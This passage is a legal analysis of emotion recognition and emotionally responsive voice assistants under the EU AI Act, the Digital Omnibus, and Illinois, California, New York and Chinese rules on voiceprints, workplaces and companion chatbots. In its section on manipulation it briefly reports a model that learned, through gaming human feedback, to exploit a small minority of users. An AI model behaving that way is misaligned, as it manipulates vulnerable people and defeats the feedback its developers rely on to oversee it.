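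Under Recital 18, detecting a raised voice or a whisper is not emotion recognition unless the system uses it to infer what the person feels. For example, if a caller becomes much louder, an assistant that turns up its own volume because the room is probably noisy is outside the definition, but one that concludes the caller is angry and apologises is inside it. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) also treat detecting an "angry attitude" as emotion recognition, so a company can't avoid the definition by calling an emotion an attitude.

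Recital 18 also excludes physical states such as pain and fatigue from the definition of emotion recognition, which leaves a gap. A system that labels a flat "I'm fine" as "sad" is an emotion recognition system, but one that labels the same voice "tired" may not be. A regulator could ask the second system's vendor for evidence that the label tracks lack of sleep better than low mood.

The word "intentions" may matter more for manipulation. The Act doesn't define it, but the Future of Privacy Forum suggests that an intention concerns the future, such as an employee's plan to resign. On that view, the cancellation line that labels callers "hesitant" when they pause is inferring an intention, even though the label was no use for telling how unsure they felt. It would be harder to argue that an assistant was inferring intentions if it had learned to soften its voice after a pause without producing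 any label.

### The ban in workplaces and education

Article 5(1)(f) bans AI systems that infer people's emotions in workplaces and educational institutions. Recital 44 cites scientific doubts and the imbalance of power, since an employee or student may be unable to refuse a mood score.

The Commission interprets workplace and education settings broadly in its 2025 guidelines on prohibited practices. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, these settings cover any physical or virtual space where people work, as well as recruitment, school admissions and students of every age. The Dutch data protection authority also includes working from home and online learning.

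In other respects the ban is narrower than the definition. It mentions emotions but not intentions, so it might not cover software that predicts from an employee's voice that she plans to resign, although the Dutch authority thinks it covers intentions too. The article doesn't mention biometric data, but the Commission interprets the ban as applying only to emotions inferred from such data. Under that interpretation, the ban doesn't cover an employer that infers frustration from the wording of staff emails.

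The Act makes exceptions for medical and safety reasons, and the Commission interprets both strictly. Therapeutic systems qualify only if they are medical devices with a CE mark, which indicates that a product meets EU requirements. General monitoring of stress or burnout does not qualify. The safety exception covers protecting life and health, but not preventing fraud or protecting property. An employer that relies on it can't reuse the data for anything else. An employer that gave its staff an assistant like EmBot, which starts a conversation when a wearable detects stress, would probably need to show that the assistant was a certified medical device.

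### One call, two voices

Suppose an insurer records a call between its employee Marta and a customer whose claim is late. The recording could support several kinds of analysis, which the Act treats very differently.

| What the insurer does with the recording | Position under the Act |
|---|---|
| Rates Marta's voice for anger | Banned |
| Rates the customer's voice for anger | Not banned, but requires notice and becomes high-risk in December 2027 |
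| Infers Marta's mood from a transcript | Outside the ban on the Commission's reading |
| Ranks Marta by how angry her customers sound | Probably outside the ban, but high-risk from December 2027 |

BusinessWorld's *EU lays out guidelines on misuse of AI* reported on the Commission's guidelines, under which employers can't use webcams and voice recognition to track employees' emotions. But according to the guidelines, Article 5(1)(f) does not prohibit a call centre from tracking its customers' anger or impatience. The draft guidelines on high-risk systems describe similar uses, such as estimating customer satisfaction or deciding when to pass an angry caller to a human.

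The software has to work out who is speaking if the insurer stores Marta's voice and the customer's on one audio track. If Marta speaks for five minutes per call and the software mistakes 4% of her speech for the customer's, it rates 12 seconds of her voice in each call, or eight minutes over a day of 40 calls. Wolters Kluwer's *The Prohibition of AI Emotion Recognition Technologies in the Workplace* notes that deployers need safeguards to prevent the detection of workers' emotions. Recording each speaker on a separate track would prevent most of the software's mistakes.

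The problem in the last row of the table is harder to fix. Customers may sound angrier when Marta sounds irritated, so ranking her by their anger gives the insurer some of the information about her emotions that the ban was meant to withhold. The Act treats this ranking as monitoring workers' performance, which is legal but high-risk.

Recital 44 justifies the ban by the power that employers have over workers, but customers can also be in a weak position. A customer with a late claim can't take it to another insurer, and someone who wants to leave a company may have to use its cancellation line.

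The Commission's guidelines also allow a call centre to analyse an employee's emotions for that employee's training. The results must not reach human resources or affect assessment, promotion or any other part of the working relationship. An employee could, for example, practise with a simulated angry customer and see how tense their own voice sounded.

The Act itself contains no such exception. Article 5(1)(f) lists only medical and safety reasons, which suggests that Parliament and the member states did not mean to allow a third. The Commission can reply that the ban exists because employers might misuse the results, so it has little purpose if the employer never sees them. That is a reasonable argument for amending the Act but a weak one for ignoring its wording. Marta may also feel unable to turn down training that her manager recommends. The guidelines don't bind courts, so a company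 that relied on the allowance would risk a court rejecting it.

### Manipulation and exploited vulnerability

The Act also bans some manipulation directly, whether or not a system recognises emotion. Article 5(1)(a) applies if an AI system meets four conditions:

1. It uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
2. Their objective or effect is to distort people's behaviour materially, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
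3. People make a decision they would not otherwise have made.
4. This causes significant harm, or is reasonably likely to.

The Act's ban on manipulation can apply even if a company doesn't intend the harm. In its guidelines on prohibited practices, the Commission includes systems that learn manipulative techniques during training, for example by gaming human feedback. This is relevant to models like the one Williams and colleagues trained, which learned to exploit a small minority of users although nobody told it to.

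The cancellation line shows how hard the other conditions are to meet. A randomised trial could provide good evidence that the line's soft offer changed the decisions of about 45 of the 300 callers who paused, but it couldn't identify which ones. It is debatable whether the voice impaired those callers' ability to make an informed decision, because they all knew the price and the discount.

The largest obstacle to applying Article 5(1)(a) is proving significant harm. Each retained customer pays £240 over the following year. Most people would not call that significant harm, and some customers may be glad they stayed. BusinessWorld reported that one of the Commission's examples concerns manipulating users into "substantial financial commitments". Article 5(1)(a) mentions harm to a group, so a regulator could argue that the losses should be added together. At a million calls a year, the extra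 payments would total £10.8 million. It is uncertain whether a court would accept this argument. Significant harm would be much easier to prove if the assistant were selling high-interest loans.

Article 5(1)(b) bans exploiting people's vulnerabilities, but only those due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. For the ban to apply, there must also be a material distortion of behaviour and significant harm. The ban does not cover grief, tiredness or the strain of a bad day, although these are the temporary weaknesses that a voice is most likely to reveal. Exploiting them is illegal under the Act only if it meets the conditions for manipulation.

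People who stammer might have a better claim, since their pauses trigger the soft offer more often. A regulator would still have to show that the assistant exploited a vulnerability caused by the disability, which would be difficult if the soft offer were no more effective on people who stammer than on anyone else.

### High-risk status

An emotion recognition system that the Act doesn't ban is high-risk under point 1(c) of Annex III, the Act's list of sensitive uses. From December 2027, its provider must manage its risks, document how it works, build in logging and human oversight, and achieve an appropriate level of accuracy. Deployers must follow the provider's instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system and keep its logs.

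The Act's accuracy requirement leaves a problem unsolved. A provider could report excellent accuracy against listeners' labels, but a regulator would have to ask for a different test to find out whether the system was right about what the speaker felt.

The Commission's draft examples of high-risk systems include police body cameras that look for aggression and a smartwatch that helps its wearer recognise their own mood. The watch is high-risk even if only the wearer sees the results, so Amazon's Halo wristband would probably have qualified, although wearers had to turn on its voice scoring. Treating the watch and the police camera alike seems heavy-handed, since a person who misreads their own mood score is in less danger than someone who an officer wrongly thinks is about to attack.

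Some systems on the Annex III list can avoid high-risk status if they only perform a narrow or preparatory task, but never if they profile people, which means automatically evaluating aspects of a person. Labelling an identifiable caller's emotions very likely counts as profiling. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) state that all emotion recognition systems are high-risk unless the Act prohibits them. Releasing a system under an open-source licence doesn't exempt it either.

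Providers may also struggle to certify their systems. Article 43 lets the provider of a biometric system assess its own compliance only if it applies official technical standards or specifications; otherwise, an independent body must do the assessment. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, reports that the standards bodies had missed two deadlines and published only one of the standards for high-risk AI, the one on quality management. If the rest are late again, companies that sell emotion recognition may all need outside assessors at about the same time.

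### What people must hear before a system analyses them

Under Article 50(3), deployers must tell everyone exposed to an emotion recognition system, including children, that it is operating. The duty covers both live analysis and later analysis of recordings. The notice must be clear, accessible to people with disabilities, and given no later than the first exposure. Some law enforcement uses are exempt.

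A call centre could comply with Article 50(3) by telling callers, "This call uses software that estimates how callers feel." The European Commission explains that the AI Act doesn't require the notice to give reasons for using the software. An insurer needn't mention that angry callers reach a human sooner, and a cancellation line needn't mention that hesitant callers get a softer offer. Callers have to learn the purpose from the privacy information that data protection law requires. Article 50(3) gives them no right to refuse the analysis, and a notice doesn't make a prohibited system legal.

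If the insurer decides in 2027 to analyse emotion in calls recorded in 2025, it is too late to warn customers during the call. The safest course would be to contact them before starting the analysis.

Article 50(1) separately requires providers to design voice assistants so that people know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. A caller who knows the assistant is AI may still not know that it is estimating their mood.

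### Fines, dates and the Digital Omnibus

The Digital Omnibus on AI, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), amended the Act. It is dated 8 July and appeared in the Official Journal of the European Union on 24 July, days before the high-risk rules for emotion recognition would have taken effect. It postponed those rules by 16 months but kept the ban on emotion recognition at work and in education in force.

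| Rule | Applies from | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|
| Bans on manipulation, exploitation, and emotion recognition at work or in education | 2 February 2025 | €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover |
| Telling people about emotion recognition | 2 August 2026 | €15 million or 3% |
| Telling people they are dealing with AI | 2 August 2026 | €15 million or 3% |
| Marking synthetic speech as AI-generated | 2 August 2026, or 2 December 2026 for systems already on the market | €15 million or 3% |
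| High-risk requirements for emotion recognition | 2 December 2027 | €15 million or 3% |

The maximum fine is the higher of the two amounts, or the lower for small companies. A company with a turnover of €2 billion could therefore be fined up to €140 million for analysing its employees' emotions, and up to €60 million for failing to tell customers that it analyses theirs. For a small company with a turnover of €10 million, the limits would be €700,000 and €300,000.

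In December 2026, a call centre that analyses customers' emotions has to tell them so, but the Act's accuracy and oversight requirements do not apply for another year. The European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026) announces the other change that month, a ban on AI that generates non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material. The Omnibus added this ban, which has little to do with emotion.

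Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that the Omnibus also expands the enforcement role of the Commission's AI Office and widens the legal basis for processing personal data to detect bias. The wider legal basis could help developers test whether a recogniser keeps mistaking the effects of Parkinson's disease for sadness, since that test requires health data.

National market surveillance authorities share enforcement of the Act. An earlier case under the GDPR suggests they might demand more than a fine. When Hungary's data protection authority fined a bank for analysing emotions in recorded calls, it also ordered the bank to stop. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, it required a separate assessment of employees' interests because of their subordinate position, much the same concern that later led to the Act's ban.

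The Commission has finished its guidelines on the duty to inform, but in mid-2026 it was still consulting on a draft of those for high-risk systems. Secure Privacy, a compliance company, reported that the final version was due by the end of the year. The draft's wording on the question that matters most for general voice assistants could still change.

### A general assistant that responds to tone

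OpenAI built GPT-Live for conversation and does not claim that it infers emotion. If it still answered more gently when a user sounded miserable, without labelling the emotion, whether it was an emotion recognition system would depend on the words "for the purpose of" in Article 3(39).

On a narrow reading, a system's purpose is whatever its provider intends. Article 3(12) defines intended purpose by the system's instructions, advertising and technical documentation, so if none of these mentions emotion, a gentler reply is only a side effect. The Act's wording supports this reading, because the ban on manipulation covers techniques with a harmful "objective, or the effect", whereas the definition of emotion recognition refers only to purpose. The narrow reading is also more practical, since a definition based on effects might cover nearly every model that works on raw audio.

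On a broad reading, a system can have several purposes, and a developer who wants an assistant to comfort people who sound upset also wants it to infer that they are upset. The definition does not require a label. Under the draft guidelines, systems that learn from data how to detect emotions qualify, and AI companions might too if their providers intend them to infer emotions from voice calls.

Under the draft, if a provider presents a general-purpose system as suitable for almost anything and doesn't consistently exclude high-risk uses, the European Commission would treat those uses as part of the system's intended purpose, especially if they are feasible and reasonably foreseeable. Excluding them in the terms of service would not help if the advertising suggested they were allowed. Anyone can ask a speech model "Do I sound nervous?", so saying nothing about emotion recognition could count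 against a provider.

That stretches the meaning of "purpose" considerably. The same draft separates a system's intended use from foreseeable misuse, and a provider who merely fails to rule out a use hasn't obviously intended it.

| Assistant | Narrow reading | Broad reading |
|---|---|---|
| Labels the voice "sad, 0.6" and chooses a gentler reply | Covered | Covered |
| Responds to emotion without a label, and the provider advertises this | Probably covered | Covered |
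| Responds to emotion without a label, and the provider doesn't mention it | Not covered | Probably covered |
| Uses pauses only to decide when to speak | Not covered | Not covered |

Google would find it hard to deny that responding to emotion is one purpose of affective dialog, because it advertises the feature and lets developers configure it. GPT-Live is the difficult case. The narrow reading fits the Act's text better, but a regulator shouldn't have to rely on a company's advertising. Technical documentation is also evidence of purpose, and it should describe how the developer trained the model. If the developer rewarded replies for suiting the user's emotional state, as the EchoChat researchers did, then responding to emotion was a purpose of the system, even if no emotion label ever appears. The narrow reading would exclude the system if the effect emerged by accident.

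Companies would still have an incentive to say little and avoid labels, even though labels make a system easier to inspect. Regulators could reduce that incentive by asking providers to compare how an assistant replies to the same words spoken in different tones. A provider that found tone had a strong effect on the replies, and kept that effect, could no longer claim it was unintended.

### Who deploys an assistant at home, at work or at school

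Someone who uses an assistant at home for private reasons is not a deployer, because the Act excludes personal, non-professional use. If the assistant is an emotion recognition system, this user has no duty to inform the people it listens to, and nobody has that duty unless someone else is the deployer.

The deployer is most likely the company that runs the service. The European Commission says that having authority over a system means taking responsibility for the decision to deploy it and for how it is used, and that one company can be both provider and deployer. Although a user chooses what to talk about, the company decides that tone will affect the answer. The Commission also gives the example of a pop-up that appears before a computer game starts and tells the player that the game records their face to capture emotions. Many people play such games at home, so the example makes sense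 only if the duty to inform can fall on the company behind the game.

The argument is weaker for a model that someone downloads and runs on their own computer, since no company operates it. Article 50(3) may then impose no duty on anyone. In either case, a notice in the account holder's app won't reach guests, though the duty to inform covers everyone exposed to the system. The assistant could give the notice aloud when it detects a new voice.

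At work, the deployer is normally the employer that chose the assistant, not the employees who use it on the employer's instructions. On the broad reading, an assistant that responds to tone is inferring emotions, so an employer that gives it to staff may be breaking a ban that has applied since February 2025, even if no manager sees a mood score. The Future of Privacy Forum considers it unclear whether the ban covers systems for which inferring emotion is a secondary function, such as a meeting transcriber that also detects mood. A court might well hesitate to outlaw ordinary office software because of such a feature, but until one rules, an employer that can turn the feature off has good reason to do so.

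The rules fit freelancers badly. The Commission treats any activity that regularly earns money as professional, so a self-employed translator who talks to an assistant about a client's text is probably its deployer. Read literally, the ban could stop the translator from using an assistant that responds to their own mood, even though the reason for the ban doesn't apply because nobody has power over the translator in that situation.

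In education, the rules depend largely on whether an institution requires the assistant. The Commission gives students using AI to write their homework as an example of personal use. In its guidelines on prohibited practices, it says that a language-learning app may recognise emotion when people use it outside an educational institution, but not when an institution requires its students to use it. The same distinction would apply to Picard's piano tutor, which slows down when a pupil becomes frustrated. A family could use it at home, subject to the rules for high-risk systems, but a music school that required its pupils to use it would break the law.

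## Laws elsewhere that restrict or require emotion sensing

Outside the EU, some lawmakers restrict what companies may infer about people or collect from a voice, while others require companies to notice when a user is in trouble, as supporters of emotion sensing think a good assistant should. A company that sells one voice assistant in many places may have to comply with both kinds of rules, even though they are in tension.

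### Voiceprints in Illinois

Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act, passed in 2008, requires a company to get a written release before it collects a biometric identifier. The company must first state in writing what it is collecting, why, and for how long. Biometric identifiers under the Act include voiceprints, fingerprints and scans of face geometry. People can sue without proving that the collection harmed them, for $1,000 if the company was negligent and $5,000 if it acted recklessly or on purpose. Under a 2024 amendment, a person can recover only once from a company that took their voiceprint many times. Even so, a company that took voiceprints from 10,000 callers without a release could owe between $10 million and $50 million.

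The Act doesn't mention emotion or define a voiceprint, so it is unclear whether it covers emotion analysis that doesn't identify anyone. In *Carpenter v. McDonald's* (2022), a customer sued over a drive-through voice assistant that allegedly measured features of his voice such as pitch and volume. A federal judge in Illinois let the case proceed, finding it reasonable to infer, though far from proven, that the assistant had collected a voiceprint. In *Zellmer v. Meta* (2024), a federal appeals court in California ruled for Meta because its measurements of non-users' faces could not identify anyone.

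The appeals court's reading fits the word "identifier" better, but it doesn't bind Illinois courts. On that reading, a record of someone's average pitch and pause lengths is probably not a voiceprint, because many people share similar values. The vectors inside a speech model are harder to classify because they may contain enough detail to tell speakers apart, even if the company only uses them to choose a gentler reply. A cautious company would test whether anyone could identify speakers from the data it stores, and ask for a release if so.

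### Laws that name emotion

A newer Illinois law, the Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act of 2025, prohibits licensed therapists from letting AI detect a client's emotions or mental state. The ban isn't limited to biometric data, so a therapist can't avoid it by analysing transcripts instead of recordings. A system like UbiMyTherapist, which estimates emotion from speech, text and heart rate, would be hard to use in an Illinois clinic.

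California's AB 1883 was still a bill in September 2026, when *California targets AI emotion recognition in the workplace* (Rosanes, 2026) described it as a ban on using AI to infer workers' emotional states. By mid-October, *California Passes New AI Regulations for the Workplace* (Employment Practices Solutions, 2026) was advising employers on it as law. AB 1883 covers AI tools for monitoring staff that "can recognize or make inferences or predictions" about how someone feels, as well as tools that collect data from the nervous system.

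Because the California law uses the word "can", it covers systems based on their abilities, whereas the EU's definition of emotion recognition depends on a system's purpose. An employer that monitored staff calls with a speech model able to tell when they were upset might break the California law without ever using the model to detect emotion. The law also appears to cover tools that measure whether an employee is tired, a physical state that the EU's definition leaves out. Because it covers tools that collect workers' communications, it may also apply to software that infers frustration from the wording of emails.

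California's legislation against AI emotion recognition at work has exceptions, 林 (2026) reports in *加州立法禁職場AI情緒辨識工具 為勞工隱私權劃定界線*. Employers may still use AI monitoring for safety, and some work under federal rules or contracts, such as defence, is exempt. The fine is at most $500 per violation, so a call centre that analysed 200 employees would owe up to $100,000 if each employee counted as one violation. Courts can also add punitive damages and order the call centre to stop.

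### Who counts as a companion in California

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) requires operators of companion chatbots to maintain a protocol to prevent the chatbots from producing content about suicide or self-harm. The protocol must include referring users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service. If a reasonable person could mistake the chatbot for a human, the operator must make clear that it is AI. The operator must also remind users it knows are minors, at least every three hours, that they are talking to a machine and should take a break.

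The law defines a companion chatbot by its capabilities, including meeting a user's social needs and sustaining a relationship over several conversations. A general assistant with a memory and an expressive voice arguably qualifies, even if its maker doesn't call it a companion. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* predicts that uncertainty about general-purpose products will continue.

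The exemption for voice assistants covers only stand-alone devices, such as smart speakers, that don't sustain a relationship or generate "outputs that are likely to elicit emotional responses in the user". A speaker that sets timers in a flat voice is exempt, but it might lose the exemption after an update that lets it laugh and sigh. Phone apps can't use the exemption. The law firm ZwillGen likewise concludes that the duties apply once a system can serve someone's social or emotional needs.

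### New York's definition and its new rules for children

New York's companion law took effect on 5 November 2025. It is one of the few American statutes to mention "voice emotion AI", but only as one of the technologies a companion might use. New York State Legislature's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1700* sets three conditions, and a system must meet all of them to be a companion:

1. It remembers earlier conversations and the user's preferences.
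2. It asks unprompted questions about emotions.
3. It keeps up a dialogue about personal matters.

Many general voice assistants meet the first and third conditions, so the second may decide whether the law applies. This gives developers an odd incentive to build assistants that ignore the user's tone and so stay outside the law, since an assistant that asks "You sound upset, are you all right?" moves closer to being a companion. The law also exempts customer service and systems that companies primarily design and market for efficiency, research or technical help.

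New York requires operators of AI companions to make reasonable efforts to detect when users express suicidal thoughts or self-harm, and to refer those users to crisis services (New York State Senate, *Prohibitions and requirements*, 2025). Operators must also remind all users, not just children, that they are talking to AI, at the start of each session and every three hours (Rockland County Business Journal). Penalties can reach $15,000 a day (Mitrani, *New York’s AI Companion Safeguard Law Takes Effect*, 2025).

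*As New York’s mom Governor, I’m taking action* (Gioino, 2026) reports that Governor Kathy Hochul signed two more bills in October 2026 to stop chatbots from posing as humans. One of them is probably *S. 9051--B* (New York State Senate, 2026), which is set to take effect on 1 January 2027. It covers almost any generative AI that converses in writing or sound, so it would include both GPT-Live and Gemini Live. The restrictions protect minors, but they also apply to adults until the operator has checked their age.

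Under this text, an assistant may not ask a minor "unprompted or unsolicited emotion-based questions" that go beyond a direct response to the user's prompt. If a 15-year-old who sounds miserable asks for help with algebra, it may be illegal for the assistant to ask how they are, which is the mild response Picard recommends when a reading is uncertain. A court could decide that the miserable voice was part of the prompt, which would make the question a direct response, but the text is unclear on this.

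The bill also bars an assistant from using what a minor told it about their health or personal life more than 12 hours earlier, or in any previous session. This would stop a company from exploiting a child's confession of loneliness from last week, but it would also stop the assistant from using it to recognise that the child is getting worse. The existing duty to respond to suicidal thoughts remains in force.

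Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026) counts nearly 100 chatbot bills introduced across the states this year. In September, California passed further child-safety laws, including limits on chatbot sessions (Lecher, *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*, 2026).

### What China's final rules require

China went furthest towards requiring emotion sensing, but removed the most explicit wording from its final rules. The Cyberspace Administration of China published draft rules on human-like interactive AI on 27 December 2025. It and four other agencies issued the final Interim Measures on 10 April 2026, and they took effect on 15 July. The table compares the draft with the law firm City-Yuwa's full translation of the final text.

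| Subject | Draft | Final text |
|---|---|---|
| Emotion | Be able to recognise users' states and assess their emotions | On finding extreme mood swings, produce calming content and encourage the user to seek help |
| Dependence | Assess how dependent users are, and intervene in cases of addiction | Be able to warn of over-dependence, and on finding signs of it, remind the user that the content comes from AI |
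| Suicide or self-harm | Have a human take over the conversation, and contact a guardian or emergency contact | Intervene, for example by offering help, and contact a guardian or emergency contact |
| Long sessions | After two hours, remind the user to pause | Every two hours, remind the user to watch the time |

The final text requires providers to identify risks to users promptly, and their safety assessments must cover how they recognise users in extreme situations. A provider would therefore have a weak argument that it need only respond to risks it happens to find. The state news agency Xinhua (2026) also described the rules as requiring platforms to detect emotional distress. However, providers no longer have an express duty to assess users' emotions in general, and no article requires them to analyse users' voices.

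Providers need even less emotion sensing to assess dependence. Just Security's *China’s First AI Companion Rules Draw a New Line* (2026) points out that the safety assessment has no separate category for dependence, so it may show up only indirectly, for example in data on how long people use a service. A provider can measure usage time without analysing anyone's mood.

The Measures also prohibit providers from inducing emotional dependence by excessively catering to users, and from using psychological manipulation to push them into unreasonable decisions that harm their interests. When a user asks to leave, including by voice, the service must stop promptly and may not continue the conversation to keep them there. That would prohibit one of the tactics that researchers found companion apps using when users say goodbye.

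Whether these rules cover a general voice assistant depends on how "ongoing emotional interaction" is interpreted. When the draft appeared, the Carnegie Endowment (2026) noted that it might cover only companions or virtually all chatbots. The final text excludes customer service, question answering, work assistants and education, provided they don't involve such interaction. The rules therefore probably don't cover a cancellation line that softens its voice when callers hesitate, even though they ban manipulation.

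China's largest AI companies have treated the rules as covering personas but not general assistants. Just Security reports that Doubao and Qwen, which had about 345 million and 166 million monthly users in March 2026, shut down their user-built characters around the deadline and kept their general assistants running. This reading is convenient for the companies, but someone who confides in a general assistant every night may also be in an ongoing emotional interaction, even if the assistant has no character name.

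According to Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026), the Measures are unlikely to apply to providers based abroad. The maximum fine is only 200,000 yuan (about $30,000), but regulators can also order a provider to stop offering the service.

### One assistant under several laws

Suppose a company wants to offer the same expressive voice assistant in all these places.

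| Place | Restrictions on inferring emotion | Duties to notice a user's state |
|---|---|---|
| EU | AI Act bans it at work and in education, with exceptions; elsewhere, people must be told | No general duty in the AI Act's emotion recognition rules |
| Illinois | Written release for voiceprints; therapists may not let AI detect emotions | None in these two laws |
| California | Employers may not use AI surveillance tools that can do it | Suicidal thoughts that users of companions express |
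| New York | From 2027, limits on raising a minor's emotions unprompted | Suicidal thoughts and self-harm that users of companions express |
| China | No specific ban in the Measures, but privacy duties apply | Extreme emotion, over-dependence and crises in services with ongoing emotional interaction |

These laws directly contradict each other less often than the table may suggest, because the restrictions mostly concern workplaces, therapy and children, while the duties mostly concern companions. A company can comply with each law by offering different versions. For example, it could run a distress detector in China and leave it out of the version it sells to Californian employers.

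This works only if the detector is a separate component. If the company trains the speech model itself to respond to distress, the model has that ability wherever it is deployed. An employer could then have a tool that "can" infer emotion even with every emotion feature switched off. A safety assessment written for Chinese regulators that explains how the model recognises extreme emotion might also help a European regulator argue that emotion recognition is one of the model's purposes.

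The conflict is greatest when one person belongs to two categories, such as employee and companion user. Suppose a Californian employer gives its staff a wellbeing assistant that counts as a companion. The assistant's operator must respond if an employee expresses suicidal thoughts, but the employer may not use AI surveillance that can infer emotional states. The employer could rely on the safety exception or argue that an intention to die is not an emotional state, but neither argument is certain to succeed. The legislature should have exempted crisis detection explicitly.

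### Whether words alone are enough

Detecting distress only from users' words would resolve much of the conflict between laws that restrict emotion sensing and laws that require it. The American duties concern suicidal thoughts that a user "expresses", which most naturally means puts into words. California also requires evidence-based methods for measuring suicidal ideation, and a general emotion recogniser does not meet that standard just by agreeing with listeners about who sounds sad. In China, a provider could search transcripts for signs of crisis and check session times for signs of dependence. A regulator might still object if a provider had a recording of a user sobbing but relied only on the words "I'm fine".

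A transcript contains no voiceprint, and inferring emotion from it is generally outside the EU's definition of emotion recognition. But using transcripts instead of audio doesn't avoid laws that restrict the inference whatever its source, such as the Illinois therapy law and probably California's workplace law. A record that someone is suicidal is also health data under the GDPR, whether it came from their words or their voice.

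A company can't claim that its product ignores emotion just because its crisis detector uses only text. A full-duplex model still receives the user's tone and may adapt to it.

The main drawback is missing people who hide their distress. Tone might reveal some of them, but detection has serious consequences under these laws. If every flag from the distress detector in the earlier example led to a call to a relative, 99 of the 107 families called would get a frightening false alarm. China's final text allows such calls only when a user has clearly shown a grave danger, which in practice will usually mean that the user has said so. Tone could still justify asking the user a gentle question, though perhaps not if the user is a child in New York.
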